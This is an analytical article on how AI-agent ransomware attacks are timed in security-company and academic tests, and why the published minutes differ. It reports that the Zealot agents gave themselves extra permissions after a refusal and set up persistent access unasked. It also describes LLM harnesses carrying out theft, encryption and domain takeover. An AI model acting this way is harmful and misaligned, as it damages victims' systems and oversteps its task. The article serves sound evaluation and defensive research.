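# Timing AI-driven ransomware attacks in controlled tests: what the results can and cannot show

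## What a ransomware timing test measures

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts the files on a computer, making them and the systems that rely on them unusable. Criminals then demand money for decryption. The *#StopRansomware Guide* from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, uses the word in this sense and describes two newer practices. Many groups also copy the victim's data and threaten to publish it, a practice called double extortion. Some groups only steal data and threaten to publish it, without encrypting anything.

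Security companies, academics and government institutes have timed AI systems carrying out ransomware attacks in test environments. The reported times range from a few minutes to many hours, partly because testers can start and stop the clock at different events. For the same attack, that choice can change the published time by a factor of fifty or more.

### What the attackers do

Ransomware dates from 1989, when the AIDS Trojan went out on floppy disks, and for most of its history the only threat was encryption. *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) traces the move beyond encryption to groups such as Maze and LockBit, which also stole files. Good backups let a victim recover encrypted files but don't stop attackers from publishing stolen ones.

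Most extortion cases still involve encryption, but fewer than before. *Out of the Crypt* (2026), by Unit 42, the threat-research and incident-response arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports encryption in 78% of extortion cases in 2025, down from roughly 90% or more between 2021 and 2024. Proposed explanations are better backups, security software that interrupts encryption, faster theft, and the fines and lawsuits that follow a leak. The mix varies between firms. Unit 42 also cites the insurer Resilience, where theft-only incidents reached 65% in the second half of 2025. Chapman (2026), in *Stay Ahead of Ransomware*, warns that each firm's statistics reflect its own clients, which probably explains some of the gap.

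An attack starts with initial access, when the attacker first gains a foothold in the target, commonly through stolen passwords, phishing, or internet-facing machines with unpatched flaws or insecure settings. The attacker then moves to discovery, finding out what machines exist, which accounts control them and where the valuable data is. An ordinary employee's account usually doesn't give access to all of these machines and data, so the attacker tries to gain more privileges, ideally administrator rights over the directory server, which holds the accounts and permissions for the whole organisation.

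Lateral movement, the spread from the first compromised machine or account to others, happens at the same time. Exfiltration is the copying of data from the victim's systems to a place the attacker controls. Encryption and the ransom demand come last. Kutscher (2026) reports in *M-Trends 2026*, the annual report of Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, that ransomware groups in 2025 also targeted backups so that victims could not restore their systems. The order of these stages can vary, since discovery starts again on every new machine and a group that relies on data theft alone stops at exfiltration.

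### How a test runs

In these tests, an AI agent is a language model that plans, acts through software tools, reads the results and continues until it reaches a goal or something stops it. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and coordination. Any time a tester reports measures the combined performance of the model and the harness.

The human counterpart is the red team, a group of people authorised to attack an organisation to test its defences. According to the *red team* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, the purpose is to show what a successful attack would do and what works for the defenders.

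Many of the AI tests take place in a cyber range, a simulated computer network for attack and defence exercises. Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* why Britain's AI Security Institute started building its own. The institute had been adapting public "capture the flag" security puzzles, in which the player hunts for a hidden token, and found them unrealistic, too simple and poor at representing defensive monitoring. Its ranges have several operating systems, realistic network layouts and defensive tools.

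A ransomware timing test needs a network to attack. For *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) built eight networks with a total of 156 internal machines. They limited which machines can reach which, so that an agent has to work its way inward, and included machines with no weakness to find. Some of these networks also contain decoys, antivirus software or other defences. Builders of a test network, or range, may include a planted path, a deliberate route through the network, so that they know a solution exists. A range may also have an active defender, a person or automated system that detects and responds to the attack as it happens.

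Then the testers set a goal and a starting point. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network from the AI Security Institute in which the agent must steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. The starting point matters as much as the goal. In an assumed breach, the attacker begins inside the network, so the measured time excludes the break-in. For their internal-network tasks, Liu and colleagues give the agent an entry address. At easier settings they add a map of the network, and at the easiest they also add the specific weaknesses and some hints. Each piece of information leaves the agent less to discover, which would probably shorten any measured time.

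The testers log the agent's progress as it works. The Last Ones has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones for scoring. A run ends when the agent reaches the goal or uses up its allowance. In The Last Ones, the allowance is a token budget, which caps the text the model may read and write at up to 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words). A run that ends without success is called a censored run, and it shows only that success would have taken longer than the allowance. Liu and colleagues then check each success an agent reports against evidence from the machines, and reset the network before the next attempt.

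None of this strictly requires measuring time. Liu and colleagues plot success against the number of steps an agent has taken, and The Last Ones measures progress by milestones. Those are sensible units for comparing models, but the real time that elapses, or wall-clock time, also depends on how fast the model produces text, how long each tool takes to finish and how many agents work at once. Converting "solved within 100 million tokens" into minutes requires a timestamped log.

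### The clocks in use

Time to exfiltration runs from initial access to data leaving the network. Palo Alto Networks' *Unit 42 Develops Agentic AI Attack Framework* (2025) uses roughly those endpoints, "from initial compromise to data exfiltration", for its 25-minute simulated attack. However, "data leaving the network" could mean the first byte or the last. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike says attackers are moving through networks in under 30 minutes* (2026) mentions an intrusion in which exfiltration began four minutes after initial access, so that figure measures time to the first byte. In a large theft, the last byte can leave hours later. In a test network with one small sample file, the two moments nearly coincide, so the test won't show how far apart they can be.

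Breakout time ends much earlier. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) defines it as the period between initial access and lateral movement onto another system. It measures how long defenders have before the attacker reaches a second machine, and the attacker may not have found or taken anything by then.

Dwell time runs from the attacker's entry until the defender discovers it. A short dwell time can therefore mean a fast attacker or an alert security team. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026), another security company's review of its own cases, gives both as reasons why the median fell to three days. A test has no dwell time if nobody is looking for the intruder.

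Time to encryption is the most ambiguous of these terms. It can mean the time from initial access until files are encrypted, or only the time from the launch of the ransomware until the last file is encrypted, which leaves out the intrusion.

Times reported from real incidents vary widely. For 2025, CrowdStrike reported an average breakout time of 29 minutes, Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026) gave 72 minutes to exfiltration in the fastest cases, and Kutscher gave a median dwell time of 14 days across intrusions of every kind. These figures do not contradict one another, because they measure different intervals in different sets of victims.

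### One invented attack, many attack times

In a hypothetical attack, a criminal who sells access to business networks gets into a company employee's laptop on a Tuesday morning, and a ransomware group buys the access.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 09:00 | The seller gains a working position on the laptop |
| 11:30 | The ransomware group logs in through it |
| 11:50 | The group reaches a second machine |
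| 12:40 | The group obtains administrator rights over the network |
| 13:10 | The first byte of stolen data leaves |
| 15:40 | The last byte leaves |
| 22:00 | The group launches the encryption |
| 22:45 | The ransomware finishes the last file |
| Wednesday 07:30 | Staff arrive and find the ransom note |

The same day yields all of the following "attack times":

| Clock | From the seller's entry | From the group's login |
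|---|---|---|
| Breakout time | 2 h 50 min | 20 min |
| Time to administrator rights | 3 h 40 min | 1 h 10 min |
| Time to exfiltration, first byte | 4 h 10 min | 1 h 40 min |
| Time to exfiltration, last byte | 6 h 40 min | 4 h 10 min |
| Entry to last encrypted file | 13 h 45 min | 11 h 15 min |
| Dwell time | 22 h 30 min | 20 h |

Encryption alone, from launch to last file, took 45 minutes. Depending on which interval is timed, the attack's duration could reasonably be reported as anything from 20 minutes to 22 and a half hours. Two of the intervals both lasted 4 h 10 min, so two testers could publish that figure and seem to agree when they had measured different intervals.

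The two columns exist because, in real cases, the group that gains access may hand it to another group. Kutscher reports that the median gap between an initial access event and the hand-off to a second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because sellers increasingly install the buyer's tools during the first infection. Which event starts the clock hardly matters when the gap is 22 seconds, but could affect the result more than anything else when it is eight hours.

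After it finishes stealing data, the group waits six hours and twenty minutes for people to go home before it launches the ransomware. Sophos found that attackers deployed 88% of ransomware outside business hours. Real attack times therefore include idle periods that are unrelated to skill. An agent in a cyber range has no reason to wait for the evening unless instructed to.

### What falls outside the clock

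Much of a criminal's work happens before any of these clocks start. The attacker has to choose a victim, then either write phishing messages and wait for a reply or buy access. Chapman cites an average asking price for access of about $671 in 2025, from the blockchain-analysis firm Chainalysis. In an AI test, someone also has to build, test and fix the harness, and may rehearse on the same network before the timed run. Negotiation and payment can continue long after the last file is encrypted.

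Whether the omissions matter depends on the question. A security team that wants to know how quickly it must react after a break-in can ignore the attacker's weeks of preparation. That preparation does matter when estimating how much human work the AI replaced, because a ten-minute run may have required a month of engineering. The engineering time per victim is much lower if the attacker can reuse one harness against a hundred victims instead of rebuilding it for each one.

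Raz and colleagues state explicitly that their prototype starts on a machine the attacker has already infected, and that it leaves out gaining privileges, spreading across a network, negotiation and payment. It covers only the end of an attack, which involves finding sensitive files, stealing, encrypting or destroying them, and then writing the ransom note. The Last Ones mostly covers earlier stages. Its agent has to get through a network to the database, and the task ends once the data is out. The internal-network tasks of Liu and colleagues involve taking control of more and more machines. Times from three such tests would measure largely different things, even if each test were labelled "ransomware".

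Many tests labeled "ransomware" for their scenario run no ransomware and encrypt nothing. They stop once the attacker has stolen data or gained administrator rights. This is reasonable because stolen data is enough for extortion, and an attacker with administrator rights over a network can usually launch encryption with ordinary software that needs no AI. But the time to gain administrator rights is not the time to complete either kind of attack, since the attacker does not yet have anything to demand a ransom for. Most extortion cases also still involve encryption, which a test that stops at data theft does not time.

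### The older practice of timing encryption alone

Earlier speed tests timed only that last stage. For some time the main comparison came from the criminal group LockBit, which had posted a table of encryption speeds for more than 30 ransomware families, with its own in first place. In 2022 Splunk, which sells software for analysing computer logs, ran an independent test.

In *An Empirically Comparative Analysis of Ransomware Binaries*, Davis describes a test of ten ransomware families, with ten samples from each. The team ran every sample on four kinds of Windows machine, two desktop and two server, with medium and high specifications. Splunk's *Gone in 52 Seconds and 42 Minutes*, a shorter account of the same work, puts the total at 400 runs. Each machine held 98,561 files totaling 53.83 GB and had no antivirus software. For nine of the families, a script elsewhere on the network launched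 the samples remotely, as human operators do in real campaigns. The team started the tenth, Babuk, by hand because it would not run reliably when launched remotely. The Windows logs recorded when the ransomware finished with each file.

The fastest sample, from LockBit, took 4 minutes and 9 seconds, while the slowest, from Babuk, took 3 hours and 35 minutes, about fifty times as long for the same files. Yet Babuk was the second-fastest family by median time, at 6 minutes and 34 seconds against LockBit's 5 minutes and 50 seconds. Better hardware sped up some samples but not others, and a few families ran worse or crashed on the faster machines.

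The widely repeated "overall median" of 42 minutes and 52 seconds is not quite a median. Davis labels it "average of the median" in the table of results. The median of the ten family medians in that table is about 33 minutes 40 seconds, and their mean is about 44 minutes. Two slow families, Maze and Mespinoza, raise the average. SC Media pointed out that the figure drops below half an hour without them.

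Even here the stop event is open to argument. LockBit is fast partly because it encrypts only 4 KB of each file, which is enough to ruin the file, so a "finished" run leaves most of the data unencrypted. Davis also notes that the worst moment may come when the ransomware reaches one critical file, long before it reaches the last. Adding 43 minutes to an AI agent's time to exfiltration does not give the length of a full attack, because the 43-minute figure is for single machines with about 54 GB of files each, and a real attacker encrypts many machines of different sizes at once.

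Davis compared the 43 minutes with the median dwell time of three days that Mandiant had reported for ransomware in the Americas, and concluded that defenders must catch intruders before encryption begins. That advice is sound, but the three days are counted from the attacker's entry and include the time spent finding the important machines and gaining control of them. The 43 minutes start only when the ransomware is launched, after all of that is done. Most timing tests of AI agents cover some of the work before launch, which Splunk's script skipped.

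## Timed demonstrations by security companies

Several of the attack times in circulation come from companies that sell protection against such attacks. In May 2025 Palo Alto Networks reported a simulated ransomware attack that took 25 minutes. In April 2026 its Unit 42 team described Zealot, a set of AI agents that stole data from a test cloud. The theft took two to three minutes, according to a second-hand account. Mittelman, Soprin and colleagues (2026), who work for the network security company Cato Networks, reported in July in *The Agentic Attacker* that their agent took 40 minutes to gain domain administrator rights, which give control over the accounts and machines of an organisation's network.

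It would make little sense to rank these times, because the three clocks start and stop at different events.

| | 25-minute simulation | Zealot | Cato Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | "Initial compromise", with no further definition | A virtual machine inside the cloud | Outside the network, with a low-level login from phishing |
| Stop | Exfiltration | Exfiltration | Domain administrator rights |
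| Network | No details | An isolated part of Google's cloud with planted weaknesses | A lab version of a company network |
| Model and harness | AI "at every stage"; no names | Unnamed models; one supervisor and three specialist agents | GPT-5.5 with an agent platform, attack tools and written guidance |
| Human help | No details | One prompt, plus people breaking loops | One prompt in the fastest run; better guidance between scenarios |
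| Number of runs | No details | No details | Six scenarios; no count of attempts |
| Failures disclosed | None | Loops and dead ends, without a count | Failed attempts, without a count |
| Time | 25 minutes | None from the company; "two to three minutes" second-hand | 40 minutes for the fastest success |

### The 25-minute simulation

Most of the May 2025 post previews future attacks. Palo Alto Networks describes seven specialised agents that an attacker might chain together, one each for reconnaissance, getting in, running malicious code, keeping access, avoiding detection, discovery and exfiltration. None is for lateral movement or encryption, although the company calls its simulation a complete ransomware attack. Only a few sentences cover the timed result. In them, the company gives the interval measured and the time of 25 minutes, and says that Unit 42 used AI at every stage.

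The company doesn't name a model or describe the network, the defences that were switched on or the part that people played. It also doesn't give the number of runs or the amount of data the attack copied. Any of these could change the time a great deal. For example, a simulation that copies one sample file reaches its stop event almost as soon as it finds the file. In a real break-in at a municipal government, described in Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2025* (2025), the RansomHub group took 500 GB within seven hours of getting a foothold.

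Readers of the post could also easily credit the simulation with more than Unit 42 reported. The post illustrates each of the seven agents with an example, but Unit 42 gives no result for any of these examples. In one, the agent reads a target's job advertisements to work out what software the company runs. In another, a finance chief ignores a phishing email and the agent tries again through a different channel. In the example about keeping access, the agent restores its foothold "days later", after a security scan has removed it, which cannot have happened in a 25-minute run. The only link to the test is a remark, in the passage on exfiltration, that "this kind of automation" made the 25 minutes possible.

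It isn't clear whether an AI agent carried out the attack. In the May post, Palo Alto Networks presents the result alongside Unit 42's new framework of autonomous agents and calls the speed "powered entirely by AI". Three months earlier, in its incident response report, the company had described the same test more modestly, as an "AI-assisted" simulated attack with generative AI integrated at each stage. That description would fit either a team of autonomous agents or a skilled person who consulted a chatbot at every step. It is safest to treat 25 minutes as the time for an AI-assisted attack in which people did an unknown share of the work.

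### Where the 25 minutes came from

The 25-minute figure was first published as a prediction. Palo Alto Networks' *Unit 42 Predicts the Year of Disruption and Other Top Threats*, dated 21 November 2024, forecast that the time to exfiltration would keep falling in 2025, "dropping as low as 25 minutes for some incidents". It did not mention a test. The incident response report, published in February 2025, gave the same 25 minutes as the result of the simulation, with the caution that the results were "lab-based".

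Unit 42 hasn't explained why the forecast matched the test. The team may have already run the simulation by November and based the forecast on it, or the forecast may have come first and a later test happened to produce the same number. The first explanation is likelier, because an independent test is unlikely to take exactly 25 minutes unless the testers were aiming for that time. In either case, the number did not come from a real attack.

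For some months Palo Alto Networks kept it clear that the figure came from a simulation. Its e-book for security executives, *Five Security Concerns in 2025 for CISOs and How to Address Them* (2025), still attributes the figure to "internal simulations". The trade press also stayed close to the original, although SecurityBrief wrote that a controlled experiment had cut the time to "as little as 25 minutes", which suggests the fastest of several results. Unit 42 had published only one result.

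In September 2025, a post on the company's own blog presented the 25-minute figure as fact. In *The Ransomware Speed Crisis*, De Angelo (2025) wrote that certain attacks are over within 25 minutes, with all the data already stolen, but the link behind that claim leads to the forecast of November 2024. The next paragraph describes incidents of under 30 minutes as something experts predict for 2025, and links to the same forecast. The closing summary leaves out the prediction and states that ransomware attacks that took nine days in 2021 "now complete in as little as 25 minutes".

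The sentence may still be true of some real attacks. Palo Alto Networks found that attackers took data within the first hour in nearly one in five of its 2024 cases, and in the intrusion CrowdStrike reported, exfiltration began after four minutes. But these cases are separate evidence. The forecast, the simulation and the September post amount to one source for 25-minute attacks, because one is an unexplained laboratory result and the other two repeat its number. Palo Alto Networks also claims a hundredfold speed-up, but it compares the laboratory result with the median of real incidents rather than with a manual run of the same exercise.

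### Zealot, an attack inside a test cloud

Unit 42 disclosed much more about Zealot. Palo Alto Networks says it built Zealot because most public discussion of autonomous attacks on cloud systems was speculation, and defenders could not tell whether the threat was immediate or distant.

Zealot is a harness with four parts: a supervisor agent and three specialists, for networks, web applications and cloud services. The supervisor receives the goal and keeps a running record of the machines, credentials and data found so far. It gives one specialist a single instruction. The specialist works out how to carry it out and reports anything significant, and the supervisor then chooses the next move. The specialists don't see the wider record, because Unit 42 found that limiting what they saw kept them reliable. The arrangement also lets the operator use cheap models for repetitive work and a stronger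 one for planning. However, the specialists take turns, so a run can take longer than it would if they worked in parallel.

Unit 42 prepared an isolated environment with deliberate weaknesses in Google's cloud as the target. Zealot started on a virtual machine inside that environment, which makes this an assumed-breach test. In its only instruction, Unit 42 told Zealot where it was running and asked it to take sensitive data from a database service.

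The published attack has four phases. The network specialist found a connected network and a machine on it running a web application. The application specialist used a flaw in that application to obtain a credential. The cloud specialist used the credential to list the available datasets and picked one with "production" in its label, a sign that it held real business data. The system refused access, so the agent gave itself further permissions and copied the data out by another route. A large company may have hundreds of datasets with such a label, so an attacker there would need longer to find one worth stealing.

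Unit 42 wanted Zealot to run without people but found that it still needed them. In several scenarios, an agent entered a loop that only a person could break. The network specialist agent kept examining one machine in depth, though a human observer could immediately see that it was irrelevant. Left alone, the agent sometimes reached the same conclusion after spending "significant time and resources". A person who ends a loop early shortens the run by an unknown amount, so the recorded time reflects both the agents and the person supervising them.

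The agents sometimes did more than the task required. After taking over one machine, Zealot set up a way to get back into it without being asked. Keeping access is an ordinary stage of an intrusion, and Palo Alto Networks lists it as one in its own post of May 2025, so the company's view that this behaviour marks a shift towards "emergent intelligence" and new methods of attack seems too strong. The behaviour does show that an agent may spend time on steps outside the goal, and a tester who wants to measure only the time to exfiltration has to decide whether to count those steps.

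Unit 42 published no duration for any of this. Its write-up uses phrases such as "machine speed" and "in seconds", but gives no start time, stop time or number of runs. SecurityWeek's independent account, *AI Can Autonomously Hack Cloud Systems With Minimal Oversight*, gives no duration either. The "two to three minutes" comes from an article in the trade publication Dark Reading, as summarized in daily.dev's *'Zealot' Shows What AI's Capable of in Staged Cloud Attack*. According to that short summary, it was the time from initial access to exfiltration.

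Even if the figure is right, it is unclear when the timing started. Zealot already had a working position in the cloud when it received its instruction, and by the usual definition that was initial access. However, Unit 42 uses "initial access" for the second phase in its own list, when the application specialist breaks into the web application. Timing from that point would leave out the first phase's scanning, the kind of work on which the network specialist got stuck. The two to three minutes could therefore cover the whole run or only the part after the slowest search.

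SC Media's *AI-driven cloud attacks reach ‘functional’ maturity, says Unit 42* quotes Heath Renfrow, co-founder and security chief of Fenix24, who considers the demonstration valuable. He says it shows AI combining known techniques against a "pre-weakened environment", with a clear objective and enough tools, but doesn't show autonomous hacking in the wild.

Unit 42 in effect answers that the weaknesses it planted exist in most cloud environments today. That may well be true of each weakness alone, but Zealot needed a chain of them, and Palo Alto Networks itself points out that removing any one link stalls the whole operation. If three such weaknesses were each present in 70% of environments and occurred independently, only about 34% of environments would have all three. The real share could be higher, because an organisation careless about one setting tends to be careless about others and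 the weaknesses therefore probably cluster, but Unit 42 did not measure it. The team guaranteed that a route existed by planting the full chain, and the test measured how long Zealot took to follow it.

### Cato's 40 minutes to domain administrator

The Cato agent started outside the target's network, further back than Zealot. According to CyberScoop's *Forget the model*, the researchers gave it an attack machine, the target's public internet address and a set of low-level login details, as if from a successful phishing message. They did not tell it what kind of server it faced, which software version the server ran, how the internal network was laid out or which route to take. The agent had to discover these things itself, so its 40 minutes include more searching than a test that supplies this information. The 40 minutes do not include the phishing, which could take days in a real attack.

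The 40-minute measurement also stops early, when the agent gained domain administrator rights. Mittelman and colleagues report that the agent performed exfiltration activities at some point in the research, and that in one run it built its own channel for moving data through a machine it already controlled. But because the 40 minutes only covers the time to administrator rights, a reader cannot subtract 25 from 40 to find how much faster one system was than the other.

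Human attackers have managed a similar pace. The Palo Alto Networks report describes a real intrusion in which the group Muddled Libra talked its way past a help desk and, within 40 minutes, controlled an account with high privileges over the domain. The group started from a more powerful account than the one Cato supplied, and it attacked a real company's network. The two figures match by coincidence, but the case shows that a time of 40 minutes is not in itself evidence of superhuman speed.

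Cato tried six scenarios, and the 40 minutes is the time of the fastest success. The researchers acknowledge that some attempts failed, but in their post they don't give the number of attempts or failures, or the times of the slower successes. They refer readers to a longer paper for the full methodology and results. Readers can't estimate a typical time from the fastest one alone. Some retellings made the attack sound slightly faster, as happened with the 25 minutes. Infosecurity Magazine's *Single Prompt Enables ChatGPT to Execute Full Cyber-Attack Chain, Researchers Claim* opens with "under 40 minutes" and later gives "approximately 40 minutes".

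In another retelling, ReversingLabs credits Cato with two full successes in ten attempts at a 32-step attack, but neither the success rate nor the step count appears in Cato's post. The AI Security Institute's simulated corporate network, The Last Ones, has exactly 32 steps, so the figures probably come from a test there and should not be used to fill in the count missing from Cato's post.

All the successful runs used GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model that was publicly available at the time. Cato had also tried GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for security work, but concentrated on the general model in later scenarios because most attackers could get it. However, according to Infosecurity Magazine, Cato belongs to OpenAI's Daybreak programme for authorised security testing. Cato's post doesn't make clear whether membership changed which requests the model would refuse. If it did, an ordinary customer using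 the same model might have been slower or might not have finished.

The researchers caution that the agent's ability to change course is not evidence that it discovers new kinds of attack, and that the patterns they saw don't represent every company's network.

### Tuning a harness on the network where it is timed

Cato improved its harness during the experiment. Mittelman and colleagues attribute the progress from failed attempts to successful ones mainly to better guidance, context, tooling and orchestration rather than to a change of model. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the 40-minute run built on lessons from the earlier experiments. The researchers describe one lab environment, so they probably timed the agent on a network where they had already watched it fail.

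Revising an agent's guidance between runs can shorten its time without anyone cheating. An agent might spend two hours of its first run on a group of machines that lead nowhere. After reading the log, the team adds a line telling the agent to check another type of machine first, and the next run takes half an hour. That time is accurate, but it leaves out the two hours spent learning which machines to check. On a different network, where the first group does provide a way in, the same guidance would waste time.

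Machine-learning researchers call this problem overfitting, and guard against it by testing on data they did not train on. Similarly, a team running a timing test can develop its harness on one network, stop changing it, and then run it on a second network that neither the agent nor the people writing its guidance have seen. If an attack that took 40 minutes on the first network takes 50 on the second, the improvements were mostly general, but if the agent fails on the second, the 40-minute result came largely from familiarity with the first.

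Repairing a tool that returns garbled output will help the model on any network, but a hint about where to look may help on only one. Cato's description, "better guidance, better context", covers both kinds of tuning, and an outsider can't tell how much each contributed.

The same uncertainty affects what Cato considers its most important conclusion, that "the stack mattered more than the model". The stack is the harness together with its tools and instructions. Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircula, quoted by ReversingLabs, thinks this finding is "worth more than the 40-minute headline" and calls the model the interchangeable part. His view is plausible, and the failed attempts suggest that GPT-5.5 performed much worse without good tools. But from one scenario to the next, the guidance changed, the researchers learned more about the lab, and the choice of model narrowed from two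 to one. To isolate the effect of the harness, Cato would have had to repeat one scenario with the same model, with and without each improvement. It would also have had to test models from other developers to show that the model is interchangeable. Guy Waizel, one of the researchers, told CyberScoop that other models would probably achieve similar results, but the experiment did not test this.

The same question applies to Zealot, though less strongly. Palo Alto Networks settled on a supervisor after finding that agents without one were hard to control and repeated or contradicted each other's work. Unit 42 also built the cloud environment and knew its weaknesses. That is fine for designing a system, but it doesn't show how Zealot would perform in a cloud that someone else had set up.

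How much this tuning exaggerates the danger depends on what real attackers can practise. They can't rehearse on a victim's own network before they break in, but they can build a laboratory with the business software that most of their victims use, and carry improvements from one victim to the next. A time from a tuned harness is therefore a fair estimate of how fast an experienced attacker would be on a familiar type of network, but it is probably too fast for a first encounter with an unfamiliar one.

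### The case for these tests, and the interest behind them

These gaps matter less for some purposes. One well-documented success is enough to show a company that AI can carry out a theft from start to finish using only well-known weaknesses. The company can also decide that leaving an alert until morning is a problem without knowing the average attack time. Randolph Barr, the security chief of Cequence Security, told ReversingLabs that response plans and on-call rotas are based on an unstated assumption that an attacker needs days to gain domain administrator access. If the real time is falling towards an hour, an early demonstration of this is useful even when the exact figure is uncertain.

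The other argument is that the agents can help defenders rehearse. Palo Alto Networks planned to use its agents in purple-team exercises, in which the attacking and defending sides work together. The agents attack, the defenders see which steps raised an alert and fix what they missed, and the agents attack again. Faster attacks allow more rounds in the same week. Tuning the agents on the target network is not a flaw here, because the client wants to know whether its own network will hold against an attacker who knows it well, not how long an attack would take on other networks.

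The companies also sell defences against the attacks they describe. Zealot's write-up recommends Palo Alto Networks' products and services before it explains the experiment and at the end. De Angelo describes attacks that take under 30 minutes, then turns to the company's detection software and a response service advertised as cutting reaction times by up to 90%. SiliconANGLE's *Cato Networks launches Agentic Threat Prevention to counter AI-assisted attacks* (2026) reported the launch of a new product on 3 August, nineteen days after Cato published its experiment.

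A week later, Waizel and Mittelman (2026), in *Defeating the Agentic Attacker*, cited the 40 minutes as the reason such a product was needed and described running an attack agent against it. The product detected the attack in progress and applied restrictions, and the agent did not gain full control of the domain. The test is a reminder that an active defender can stop an attack that would otherwise succeed quickly. It is weak evidence for the product, though, because the post gives no number of attempts, time limit or comparison with other defences. Waizel and Mittelman had also both worked on the original attack research, and a defence can be tuned to one known attacker, just as a harness can be tuned to one known network.

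A commercial motive doesn't make a measurement false, and both companies published some details that weaken their own sales pitch. Unit 42 described Zealot's loops, and its post about the 25-minute result conceded that AI still amplified traditional techniques without fundamentally changing them. Cato admitted that some attempts failed. The motive is more likely to affect which number the companies put in the headline and which details they omit.

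Security is a good reason for leaving out some of those details. Cato hasn't published its exact prompts, and Infosecurity Magazine supposes this is to stop criminals from repeating the experiment. Unit 42 chose not to name Zealot's models, although it says it aims for a "transparent, reproducible framework". But a criminal would gain nothing from learning how many runs failed, how many gigabytes left the network, which defences were on, or how often the agent had attacked the same machines before.

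## Academic prototypes with published methods

Academic groups usually publish much of what the companies left out, such as the number of runs, the failures and the exact starting point, and often the code and logs. These details let readers work out what a reported time or success rate covers. Three studies from 2025 include such details for an attack on one infected machine, on a training network of five servers, and on forty simulated company networks. Newer models have since surpassed all the models used in these studies, so the results describe what older models could do. In 2026, researchers published further results for the two network studies.

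### An attack confined to one machine

Raz and colleagues, at New York University, built their Ransomware 3.0 prototype to find out whether a language model could complete an attack on an infected machine without human help, how well it would choose its targets and methods, and what traces it would leave for defenders.

This prototype contains plain-English instructions instead of the finished malicious code found in ordinary ransomware. It sends the instructions to a language model one task at a time and runs the code that the model writes in reply. After most coding tasks, the model also checks the result, and if the code failed, the model gets feedback and tries again.

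The team tested the prototype on a Windows personal computer, a Linux company server and a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer that stood in for an industrial controller. For each machine, they prepared ten collections of 200 to 500 files, with ten sensitive files in each. They used two OpenAI models that anyone can download, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Every attack began on an already infected machine and stayed on that machine.

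The success rates below are for each task, with a range where the three machines differed.

| Phase | Task | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Describe the machine | 100% | 90–100% |
| | List its files | 100% | 100% |
| Leverage | Pick out the sensitive files | 90–100% | 70% |
| | Read their contents | 10–40% | 90–100% |
| Launch | Choose what to do with them | 100% | 100% |
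| | Steal them (personal computer) | 70% | 50% |
| | Encrypt them (company server) | 90% | 80% |
| | Destroy them (controller) | 100% | 90% |
| Notification | Write the ransom note | 100% | 100% |

The larger model did badly at reading the files because it often refused, citing its rules on private data. The smaller model refused less often but made more mistakes.

Some of these successes are weaker than they look. The team defines success at identifying sensitive files as finding all ten. Yet the larger model scored 100% on the controller, where it found 48% of them on average, so the score must reflect a looser standard, perhaps that the model produced a usable list. The smaller model's encryption was counted as successful in eight runs, but the code followed the cipher correctly in only one of them. An attacker could adapt the decryption program to most of the errors, although in rare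 cases an error could make the files unrecoverable even if the victim pays the ransom.

Raz and colleagues give no summary figure for attack time, and they warn against comparing the two models' speeds because the models ran on different hardware. They recorded one run of the larger model on the company server second by second. The model started picking out sensitive files after 31 seconds, refused to read them between seconds 43 and 55, and was encrypting them at about 75 seconds. These times are much shorter than the 25 minutes of Palo Alto Networks' simulation, but this run covered a single machine that was already infected, and it encrypted nine files.

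A full run used about 23,000 tokens, which the team estimates would cost $0.70 at the prices of a commercial model.

### The prototype that became PromptLock

In late August 2025 the security company ESET (2025) announced the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. PromptLock was the New York University prototype. According to CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’*, the team had uploaded it during final testing to VirusTotal, a site that checks suspicious files. ESET found it there without knowing who had written it.

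ESET did not know that PromptLock's code came from a university, but its press release of 27 August already called PromptLock a proof of concept, and its research post added that nobody had seen it in actual attacks. The university's own account, NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware*, is therefore only partly right that security analysts "mistook it for real malware". The stronger claim, that AI ransomware had been discovered "in the wild", spread through the coverage. Raz told CyberScoop that this presentation "really made coverage widespread".

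On 3 September ESET added a note about the academic study to its post but kept its claim to have found the first known case of AI-powered ransomware. PromptLock and Ransomware 3.0 are therefore a single piece of laboratory evidence, and PromptLock is a university experiment that should not be counted as a real attack. According to NYU Tandon, the program does not work outside the lab.

### Two hours in a training network

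A ransomware group usually has to move from the first machine it breaks into to the ones that matter, which the New York prototype did not do. Happe and Cito (2025), in *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, tested an agent on this part of an attack. They used the Game of Active Directory, a public practice network for penetration testers, whom companies hire to find weaknesses by attacking. Active Directory is Microsoft's system for managing an organisation's accounts and permissions. The practice network has five servers in three domains, each with its own administrators. It also has many planted weaknesses and some simulated employees who use the network at regular intervals.

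This was an assumed-breach test. The agent controlled a machine inside the network and had a list of likely usernames, but no password. The harness used two OpenAI models, with o1 keeping a running plan and choosing the next task, and GPT-4o issuing commands to carry it out.

Happe and Cito stopped each run after two hours, and ended the experiment after six runs, when two in a row had turned up nothing new. The agent took over at least one account in every run, and five different accounts across all six. The researchers report no takeover of a whole domain, so all six runs are censored for that goal. When a run ended, the agent still had an average of between six and seven promising leads it had not followed up.

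The published measurements also show where much of the two hours went. The planning model took an average of 56 seconds to update its plan and another 33 seconds to pick the next task. An average run had about 46 of these rounds, so the agent spent roughly 68 of its 120 minutes waiting for the planner. If it started a program that expected typed input, it could lose ten more minutes before the harness stopped the program. In every run, the planner also got stuck at least once, repeatedly assigning the same unproductive task. A faster planning model or a shorter time limit on stalled programs would have improved the agent's times without making it better at attacking.

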